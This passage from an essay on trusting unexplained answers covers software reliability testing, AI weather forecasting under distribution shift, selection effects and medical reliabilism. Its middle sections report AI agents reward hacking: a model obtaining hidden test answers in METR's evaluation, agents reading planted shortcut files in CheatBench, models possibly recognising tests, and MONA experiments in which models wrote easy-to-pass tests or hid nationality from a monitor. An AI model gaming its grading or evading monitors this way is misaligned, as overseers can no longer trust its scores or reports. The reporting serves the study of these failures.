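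Their first calculation resembles Laplace's but uses hours of running instead of separate trials. An observer who starts out ignorant and watches a program run for T hours without failing should give it a T/(T + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. When t equals T, the chance is one half. So to have even odds that the program will run for another billion hours, the observer must already have watched it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce this to about 114 years.

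Starting from a favourable opinion of a system does not help much. Littlewood and Strigini work through a case in which someone wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. The tests add so little evidence that this person must essentially have believed in those odds before testing.

Fixing faults as they appear is a slow way to make a program highly reliable. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command-and-control system. By the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, the program had run almost twelve times as long, but the estimate had grown less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and removing each one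 helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also consider other evidence, such as the developers' past successes, formal proofs and backup programs written by separate teams. Each helps a little. Backups help less than one would hope because inputs that are hard for one team's program tend to be hard for another's, so the programs often fail together.

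Littlewood and Strigini accept that extremely reliable systems exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes out of service per year, until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody could have known about this reliability in advance from testing. If engineers built software that met the airliner requirement, they wouldn't find out until it had been in service for a very long time.

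One solution is to design the system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. By the rule of three, checking a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is practical on a test rig.

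All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini say that a product's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to calculate its reliability in another.

### Ordinary weather and record weather

A difference between the conditions in which people test something and those in which they use it is called distribution shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecasting system misses 1% of ordinary days and half of all extreme days. If extreme days make up 1% of the test, the overall rate of misses is

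0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 1.5%.

If the climate then changes so that 10% of days are extreme, the failure rate rises to 5.9%, although the system is the same. If the test contains no extreme days, the measured rate is 1%, and it would be 1% even if the system missed every extreme day. The rule of three therefore puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the mix of conditions in the tests. More tests with the same mix give no information about conditions that it leaves out.

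AI weather forecasting is a good example because the testing is thorough and the weather keeps producing new conditions. A conventional weather model uses physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will develop. Most AI models instead train on several decades of reconstructed past weather, without any equations of physics. They learn to predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours later from its state at a given moment. To forecast further ahead, they apply the same step to their own output. They can produce a forecast within minutes on one graphics processor.

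The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs what many consider the leading physics-based model, made an AI system operational in 2025 (ECMWF newsletter, cited in Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*). Meteorologists can score a three-day forecast at thousands of weather stations three days later. If an AI model gets worse, they will soon know, even if nobody can explain how it works.

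AI weather models now often score better on average than physics-based ones, but those averages consist mostly of ordinary days. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, August 2025) examines the exceptions. It was published in a journal in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The study covers every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place on land broke that place's 1979–2017 record for the month. The AI models were trained on data from 1979 to 2017, so every case fell outside the range of their training data for that place and month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, many of them at neighbouring places in the same heatwave.

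Across all days in 2020, most of the AI models had smaller temperature errors than ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. But on the record-breaking days, the physics model did better than every AI model at almost all lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on what the models could predict.

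Scoring only the days that turned out extreme favours any model that forecasts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues also scored the days on which a model had *forecast* a record. The physics model still scored better.

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that the comparison between the AI models and the physics model was unfair. Each AI model gives a single forecast and is trained to keep its squared errors small. Suppose tomorrow has an 80% chance of reaching 30 degrees and a 20% chance of reaching 40. The forecast that minimises the expected squared error is the average, 32 degrees, so a model trained this way will rarely forecast 40. The physics model instead follows one possible course of the weather, which may well reach 40.

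That explains why such AI models forecast too few records, but it may not explain their larger errors on the record days that did occur. In the example, a model that picked one of the two outcomes at random, with the right odds, would forecast 40 on only a fifth of the days that reached 40. Its forecasts for those days would also average 32, and its typical error would be larger than if it had forecast 32 every time. So the physics model probably had some information about record days that the AI models lacked, or else it tended to forecast temperatures that were too high. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap was widest at short lead times, when there is least uncertainty to average over.

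Wessel and colleagues' direct comparison is stronger evidence than their argument about averages. They compared two newer AI systems, each of which produces a set of possible forecasts called an ensemble, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for heat over land in 2022. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between an event's forecast probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. For record heat three days ahead, the AI systems improved on the physics ensemble's score by 24% and 21%. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with at most 21% for the AI systems.

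Part of that advantage arises because the physics ensemble's forecasts for surface temperature are too close together, a problem weather services routinely correct. After a standard correction, the physics ensemble missed no more records than the AI systems did, but its Brier score for records improved by only 14% and was still worse than that of either AI system.

Even with widespread temperature measurements, it was hard to tell which days had broken records. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained 795,818 record-breaking cases and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When the second reconstruction was the reference, the AI systems lost most of their lead and fell behind on some measures. The researchers then used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI systems did better again, by 7% to 19%.

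The two studies make it doubtful that AI models in general are worse than physics models at forecasting record heat. Some older AI models were worse on the measures Zhang and colleagues used, but the newer ones did better than ECMWF's physics ensemble in one year, for one kind of weather. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on how far AI models can go beyond their training data. A local heat record may not be very far outside that data, which usually includes a similar hot spell somewhere else.

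### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can test how a model handles a kind of event it has never seen by removing that kind of event from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. For the second, they left out every moment at which a strong tropical cyclone, roughly Category 3 or above, was present anywhere in the world. That removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a third version with a random quarter missing but all the strong storms kept in. If the second version did badly and the third did well, having less data could not be the reason.

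They then tested all three on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour within a day. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, and in these data the pressure in Category 5 storms falls below 970 hectopascals. Almost all the forecasts by the first and third versions had Lee's pressure falling below 970, but about a day late. The version that had never trained on a strong storm forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly strengthen again, with its pressure never falling below 980. Its forecasts for the 20 storms as a whole were much the same, with intensification slowing sharply as a storm approached the limit of the intensities in the training data.

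Nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were wrong, so a coastal town relying on them would have prepared for a moderate storm. The three versions scored about the same on ordinary weather around the world and on weaker cyclones, so a forecasting centre could not have told from those scores which version would fail, even after watching them every day for years.

The version trained without strong tropical cyclones had still trained on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help it forecast the strong tropical ones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from a different source and have a different pattern of winds. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the western Pacific only, the model could still forecast many Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had trained on strong Atlantic ones. A change of ocean therefore affected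 the forecasts less than a change in the type of storm. Sun and colleagues could make sense of this because meteorologists know how both types work. Someone testing an answer whose mechanism is unknown would have trouble predicting which changes of conditions matter.

The experiment used one model, and newer ones have improved. Chalumeau and colleagues compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on the tropical cyclones of 2025. The best AI system forecast the storm's position better for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. It still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, more than the physics ensemble did. These systems had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success doesn't show how they would handle a kind of storm missing from that data.

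Good average scores for position can also hide poor predictions in rare cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined an older AI model, Pangu-Weather, on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than the physics-based models overall, but worse for the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

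### When testing is enough

Testing alone can justify using an unexplained answer when there are many cases, results come back quickly, a failure does limited harm and conditions stay the same.

The number of test cases needed depends on how much harm a failure would do. Suppose each success gains one unit and each failure loses L units. With a failure rate of p, using the answer brings a net benefit on average if (1 − p) is greater than p × L. After 300 clean trials, p could still be as high as 1%, so one can count on a net benefit only if a failure loses less than about 99 times what a success gains. With ten times as many clean trials, failures can be about ten times as harmful. If there is no limit to the harm a failure might do, no number of clean trials is enough.

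Quick results matter because people usually keep using an answer while they wait to find out whether it was right. If a system makes a thousand decisions a day and its errors take two years to show, it will have made about 730,000 decisions before anyone can notice the first error. A weather service can find a bad forecast within days and go back to a physics-based forecast. MASAI's researchers had to wait up to two years after a woman's screening to know whether it had missed a cancer, and they published their final results almost five years after the first women joined. A radiologist still read every mammogram in the meantime, which limited the harm.

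It is hardest to be sure that conditions will stay stable. The climate is warming and producing new records, so a weather model's tests on past years gradually become less representative, even if the model doesn't change. Scoring can continue after an answer goes into use, and it helps to score rare and dangerous cases separately, since Sun's three versions of FourCastNet looked alike on all other cases. Separate scoring works for the kinds of cases people know to look for, once enough of them have occurred.

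Simulations give scientists a nearly ideal way to test the climate intervention. They can run many cases, see the results quickly and control the conditions, all without harming anyone. They could even assign the intervention at random to half of the simulated planets. These tests can show very reliably what the intervention does to simulated planets. But using it on the Earth would be a distribution shift, and more simulations would not show how large the shift is. There is only one Earth, so scientists cannot compare randomly chosen groups of planets, and any result would take years to measure.

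## When the answer was chosen for passing the test

The rule of three and Laplace's rule both assume that nobody picked the system because it had passed the tests. A search breaks this assumption because it tries many candidates and returns the one that scores best. If 1,000 systems each fail 2% of the time, about two will pass 300 tests without a failure, and a search will return one of them.

### The best of a thousand

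Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program proposes 1,000 drugs and none of them has any effect. Each drug gets a score from a small trial, and chance spreads the scores around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, so about two thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. Roughly one score in 740 is above 3, so one or two of the 1,000 drugs will probably score that high. The best score will be about 3.2 on average.

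Someone who saw only the winner's result would be impressed, because a useless drug tested alone would score that well only about once in 1,500 trials. Picking a candidate because it scored best produces an inflated score, a selection effect that requires no dishonesty. In a fresh trial, the winning drug's expected score is zero, because its luck in the first trial does not carry over.

Usually some candidates really are better than others, and a high score is partly merit and partly luck. If both follow bell curves and the average true effect is zero, the best estimate of a candidate's true effect is its score multiplied by

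true variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance),

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the drugs' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise still has one of 1, this fraction is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. A drug that scores 3.5 then has an expected true effect of only 0.7. It is still the best drug to choose, because the formula shrinks every score in the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. The mistake would be to expect an effect of 3.5.

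Averaging four trials of each drug would cut the noise variance to a quarter and raise the fraction from 0.2 to 0.5. But more trials reduce only the effect of luck, and a candidate can also score well for a bad reason that is the same in every trial.

### A circuit fitted to its chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search that ran on a real chip whose cells a computer can rewire. Thompson wanted a circuit of at most 100 cells that would output five volts for one of two tones and zero volts for the other. The circuit had no clock, and its cells react in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible.

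The computer began with 50 random circuits. It loaded each onto the chip, played it five bursts of each tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. It then kept the best circuit unchanged and made 49 new ones, mostly from the higher scorers, by mixing their settings and making random changes. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

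The winner of the first round put out five volts whichever tone it received. It scored slightly above zero only because of noise, so this was a selection effect in a real experiment. The measuring equipment also responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that just connected its input to its output could earn a small score every time. The search got stuck on these circuits until Thompson changed the scoring to give them zero.

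By about generation 4,100, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. He then held cells at fixed values to find out which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them, and in one case much less well. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. A designer of ordinary digital logic would try to exclude such influences, but the search kept whatever raised the score.

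The chip's temperature had varied by about ten degrees during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated or cooled the chip beyond it, the output became unsteady. When he loaded the circuit into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. He suspected that it might not work on a second chip of the same type, but he does not report trying one.

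The circuit was still of some use elsewhere. It gave steady, correct outputs for a wide range of tones that the search had never used, and another 100 generations in the new region restored a perfect score. But repeating the original test would never have revealed that the circuit depended on temperature and position. Distribution shift is a bigger danger after a search, because a search keeps anything that works under the test conditions, including things that work only under those conditions.

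Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would then score badly. He was not certain this would work, because no search can cover every combination of conditions.

### Systems that pursue the score

Thompson's program could only propose circuits, but an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, may be able to act on the files and software that grade it. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. If the reward does not quite match what the developers want, training can also strengthen ways of earning it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

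In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks Sol had obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

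The time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating attempts as failures may underrate the model, which might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts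 as success in all three rows.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents cheat when they have an opportunity. Nine agents were given difficult assignments in ten categories, from mathematical research to board games. Most assignments contained a clue to a shortcut that an honest worker would not take. For example, an agent had to use the contents of a photograph to work out where it was taken, while a file elsewhere on the computer gave the coordinates. The agent was counted as cheating if it tried to read the file, but not if it only noticed it. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Telling agents not to cheat could lower the rates substantially but did not reliably prevent cheating.

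Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. The security company Gray Swan used 25 scenarios of its own and found lower rates for the same two models, 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Opus 5.5 did far better than Grok 4.7 in both comparisons, but the rates depend on the scenarios.

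OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had Gray Swan's lowest rate, 0.8%. The model may behave better, or it may recognise when someone is testing it. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that this model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Recognising a test does not always lead to good behaviour, since agents in CheatBench that said they suspected an honesty test cheated no less often than the others. METR says it could become *more* worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

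### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should raise confidence depends on how often unsound answers pass. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 answers are sound and that 99% of the sound ones pass a test. Then 891 sound answers pass.

If 10% of the 100 unsound answers pass, they add 10 more, and the share of passing answers that are sound is

891 ÷ (891 + 10) ≈ 98.9%.

Now suppose that the machine has learned to satisfy the test, so that 95% of the unsound answers pass. The share is then

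891 ÷ (891 + 95) ≈ 90.4%.

Before the test, confidence in any one answer was 90%. Passing the first test raises it to about 99%, while passing the second barely changes it, even though sound answers pass both equally often. Even ten independent passes on tests like the second would raise confidence only to about 93%. The passes would probably not be independent, because a trick that gets an answer through one test is likely to get it through others.

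The pass rate for unsound answers is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Testers can plant answers with known faults and count how many pass. But the count may be too low, since a search may have settled on a fault *because* the test misses it, and testers don't choose the faults they plant that way.

Mathematicians used to treat the quality of the writing as a rough test of a proof. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* quotes Terence Tao as saying that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal." Bad proofs now often pass this test, so polished writing is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct. The same problem affects the explanations that machines write for their own answers.

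Formal proof checkers are much more reliable, since a working checker rejects a false statement however many drafts a model submits. But if the checker has a bug, a long search for something that passes might find it, which is another reason to run several independent checkers.

### Fresh tests and outside testers

An obvious remedy is to hold back some tests from the search and use them to check the answer it picks. Luck in the search doesn't inflate the score on these tests, and if their conditions are different, they can also show whether the answer depends on the old ones. But a held-back test works properly only once, because people who repeat the search until an answer passes are using the test to choose the answer.

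A new test can also share the old test's flaw. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish overfitting, in which a system's learned behavior does not carry over to new conditions, from reward hacking, in which the reward itself is wrong. Reward hacking can carry over perfectly. If a grading program has a weakness, an agent can exploit that weakness on questions it has never seen. Testers therefore need a different way of scoring as well as new questions.

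Suppose the machine that proposed the climate intervention had searched for something that cools the planet in every available simulation. The proposal's success in those simulations would then be weak evidence that it works, because the machine chose it for that success. Scientists could test the proposal in climate models that the machine had never used, but if those models contain the same simplified formula for clouds, an intervention that depends on an error in the formula will succeed in them too.

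Secret tests can be expensive and still leave doubt about what a score means. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a "semi-private" set of unfamiliar game-like environments when run with ARC Prize's standard software, at a cost of $26,000. With software that preserved more of its earlier reasoning, the model scored 99.9% for $19,000.

Outside testers have less reason than a developer to accept a flattering score, but they often depend on the developer for access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and that the public therefore should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.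 When METR later studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it had deep access, but key findings that informed its conclusions about risk were redacted, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Gray Swan says it pays for its own public assessments and controls their conclusions. This prevents a developer from vetoing them, but it does not give testers access to the developer's internal systems. METR thinks testers need this access to check whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitoring.

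Testers can also have people, rather than programs, judge the work. METR added more open-ended tasks to its suite in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Success on tasks that a program can score is therefore a poor guide to success on tasks that need judgement. But experts are slow and expensive, and a model can also learn to produce work they approve of.

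### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues change what the machine learns to pursue. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

An action that looks pointless can therefore win if it leads to a high reward several steps later, even when nobody understands why. Their method, MONA, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

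reward now + approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The machine can still learn long plans, but only through steps that seem sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. The model earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them, but not for writing tests that covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, followed by poor code that passed them. With another training method, MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back, so anyone choosing between the methods by measured reward would have picked the worse one.

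A second experiment used invented loan applications in which the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality and then decide from its summary. Under ordinary training it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitoring program did not catch this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's decisions changed. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

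These were small experiments, with only two steps each, designed to provoke reward hacking. They show that MONA can work, but not how well it would work on a long research project. MONA fails if approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model went on to decide, the hidden use of nationality returned. MONA also doesn't prevent a machine from gaming a single step, for instance by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

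MONA's largest drawback is that it loses good answers that no overseer would have approved. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they consider the possible harm limited, and suggest trying better monitoring first. But they warn against using a weak monitor in ordinary training, because the machine may learn to evade it.

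AlphaGo could safely pursue moves that nobody understood because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a strategy that experts don't understand might be a discovery, or it might score well only because of a mistake in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues don't think people can always tell which. A machine trained to take only steps that climate scientists endorsed would probably never have proposed the unexplained intervention, so people might have missed a safe way to cool the planet.

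## Whether a record of success is reason enough

Suppose a machine's makers have avoided these traps. They have tested its answers on new cases, changed the way of scoring and let outsiders repeat the work, and nearly all the answers were right. Still, nobody can explain any of them. The argument for relying on the machine anyway goes like this:

1. If there is good evidence that a process gives the right answer in nearly all cases of some kind, people are justified in believing its answer to the next case of that kind.
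2. Such evidence can come from comparing past answers with what happened, which doesn't require knowing how the process works.
3. People have such evidence for some opaque processes.
4. So they are justified in believing some answers from processes that nobody understands.
5. If people are justified in believing that an action will help, and waiting for an explanation would do harm, they should act.
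6. So when waiting would do harm, people should sometimes act on answers that nobody can explain.

Most of the disagreement is about which cases count as "of that kind" and when believing an answer justifies acting on it.

### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex London applied this argument to medicine in 2019. He pointed out that structural engineers can explain the design of a bridge because they know the relevant causes fairly completely, and that doctors usually don't, although critics of opaque diagnostic software expect the same kind of explanation from medical experts. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too, because when a patient differs from the people in the trials, they adjust the treatment using associations that nobody else can inspect.

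London adds that theories of mechanism have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took high doses of beta-carotene were more likely to develop the disease and to die, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, accuracy should come before explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless something makes up for the lost accuracy.

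The failed drugs show that a plausible mechanism is weak evidence of benefit, though not worthless, since researchers would presumably fail even more often if they picked compounds at random. London also reports that half the drugs that do well enough in earlier trials to reach the last stage fail there, so early success in tests can be weak evidence too.

His examples also involve two different kinds of ignorance. Nobody is sure how lithium works, but doctors have tried lithium itself on a great many patients. With diagnostic software, nobody knows how the program reaches its answers, and each diagnosis is a new answer that nobody has tested. Doctors have to rely instead on the program's record with other patients. That is reasonable for one more mammogram, but less reasonable the more a new answer differs from the old ones.

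People can die when others refuse to use what works until someone can explain it. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on alternate days. Doctors and medical students worked in the first clinic and midwives in the second. According to figures that the physician Ignaz Semmelweis later published, 1,989 of 20,042 women died in the first clinic from 1841 to 1846, or 9.9%, against 691 of 17,791 in the second, or 3.9%. Semmelweis suspected that the doctors were carrying something on their hands from the corpses they dissected, and in May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848 the death rate was about 1.3% in both clinics.

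The rate fell in the midwives' clinic too, so washing may not explain the whole drop, but the gap of six percentage points between the clinics had disappeared. In a clinic with 3,500 births a year, a gap that size means about 210 extra deaths a year. Many doctors rejected the washing, partly because it didn't fit their theories of the disease. Louis Pasteur identified the bacteria responsible in 1879. If the doctors at one such clinic had refused to wash until then, and nothing else had changed, about 6,700 more women would have died there.

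Semmelweis had an incomplete explanation, which led him to try chlorine, but other doctors did not accept it. Many doctors of the time were also sure from experience that bleeding patients helped, so acting on whatever seemed to work would have meant bleeding patients as well as washing hands. The evidence for washing was better because Semmelweis could compare two clinics.

### What counts as evidence of reliability

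In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) present computational reliabilism, an account of what that better evidence looks like when the process is a computation. They start from process reliabilism, an older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, someone who sees a cup on a table is justified in believing it is there, even if they don't know how eyes work. Durán and Formanek add that scientists should be able to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. Since nobody can check every step of a large computation, those reasons must come from outside it.

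Scientists can judge whether a program is reliable in four ways, none of which requires following its calculations. They can compare its results with known solutions and measurements, check whether a result survives changes to the model or depends on one crude simplification, look at how well similar methods have worked before, and consult experts. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies these checks to a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. A hospital might compare the program's doses with ones known to be right, see whether a tiny change in a patient's weight changes the dose wildly, find out how the method has done elsewhere, and ask oncologists whether the doses make sense.

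A record of success is only one indicator among several, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) explains why accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs, some 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups. As a check, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained the network again, and its accuracy fell to 48%.

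The check suggests that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but it doesn't show what the difference was. The labels recorded who had been in trouble with the law, so the network may have learned something about whom the police and courts pick out. Nothing in the program, or in research on crime, connected the difference with criminality. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang therefore had no justification for believing that a given person was a criminal, however accurate the sorting. On his account, a reliable program should also make proper use of scientific knowledge, and its results should survive debate, replication and trials. He admits that he has no complete answer to how people should weigh these indicators when they conflict, as they would for a hospital with an accurate program and no theory behind it.

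Instead of relying on a program's record, people could try to look inside it. Julian Newman argues that well-designed software is not opaque. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineers hide details on purpose, so that a programmer can work on one part without thinking about the rest.

Durán and Jongsma make a more general argument about using a second program to explain an opaque one. Engineers often build the second program to show which features of the input mattered to the first. A doctor then has to trust that it shows what the first program really did. Since the second program may be just as opaque, in their view this moves the problem to the second program without solving it.

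That argument proves less than it seems to. People can test the second program like any other, and they can always ask for further support for any evidence, including evidence of reliability. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. The more defensible view is that looking inside an algorithm can add to the evidence, but other evidence is sometimes enough without it.

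### Believing an answer and acting on it

Even a doctor who is justified in believing an answer may not know what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that detects when a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once as a precaution. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups accept the prediction but disagree about which risk is worse. Patients may also disagree with how a program ranks treatments, for instance if it ranks them by how long they prolong life and the patient cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma conclude that justified belief in a result is necessary for acting on it but not sufficient.

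Explaining the prediction would not settle these disagreements either, so they are not a special problem for opaque programs. But they show that step 5 of the argument is too simple, because an action can "help" by one person's standards and not by another's.

Justified belief is also probably not always necessary for acting on an answer. A doctor may give a baby antibiotics straight away even though she thinks the baby probably has no infection. She needs a well-founded estimate of the risk, and a view about how bad it would be to treat needlessly or to miss an infection.

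Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, criticise computational reliabilism for not saying how reliable is reliable enough. "Most of the time" could mean 51% or 99.9999%. They think the threshold rises with the stakes, and use a well-known example from philosophy. On a Friday, someone puts off depositing a cheque because they remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, most people would say that this person knows the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be a disaster, the person ought to check the opening hours first, even though their memory is just as good. Philosophers dispute whether stakes can affect what someone knows, but a decision-maker doesn't need to settle the dispute. On either view, people need more evidence before acting when an error would do more harm.

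Schmidt and Blatt also point out that most users cannot assess this evidence themselves and must rely on certifiers, institutions that test systems against agreed standards. Certifiers need a list of a system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. So even a sympathetic revision of computational reliabilism requires some information about a system's internals.

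### Which cases the record covers

Suppose a program has diagnosed 1,000 patients and was right about 950 of them, or 95% (the numbers here are invented). Sixty of the patients had a metal implant, and the program was right about only 36 of those, or 60%. For a new patient with an implant, 60% is a better guide than 95%. But suppose the new patient is also over 80, as were four of the sixty, and the program was right about all four. Each narrower group is more like the new patient but contains fewer cases, and the narrowest group contains only the new patient.

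Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. Someone who understood the program might know that implants disturb the scan and that age makes no difference. Without that knowledge, people have to guess which features matter, and they can't see the effect of a feature nobody recorded, however they break down the results.

IBM's Watson for Oncology is a program that recommends cancer treatments. According to Durán, only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. He contrasts this with its success in the United States, though he notes reports that many of the claims made for the program were exaggerated. The mismatch means that a hospital in Copenhagen could not rely on the American record alone, though it doesn't prove that the program was wrong.

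A record of success also applies only to the question on which the program was tested. Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used these ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered patients with asthma. London replies that the network answered one question accurately and people were tempted to use it for another. He would restrict each program to the exact task it has been validated for, test it on data from varied places, compare it with standard care in a trial and keep auditing it afterwards.

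This is good advice, but it only works if people notice that the task has changed. Here they noticed because researchers had also trained a simpler, readable model on the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If they had only had the neural network, whose workings nobody could read, they might not have found the error until patients died.

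### Errors that nobody notices

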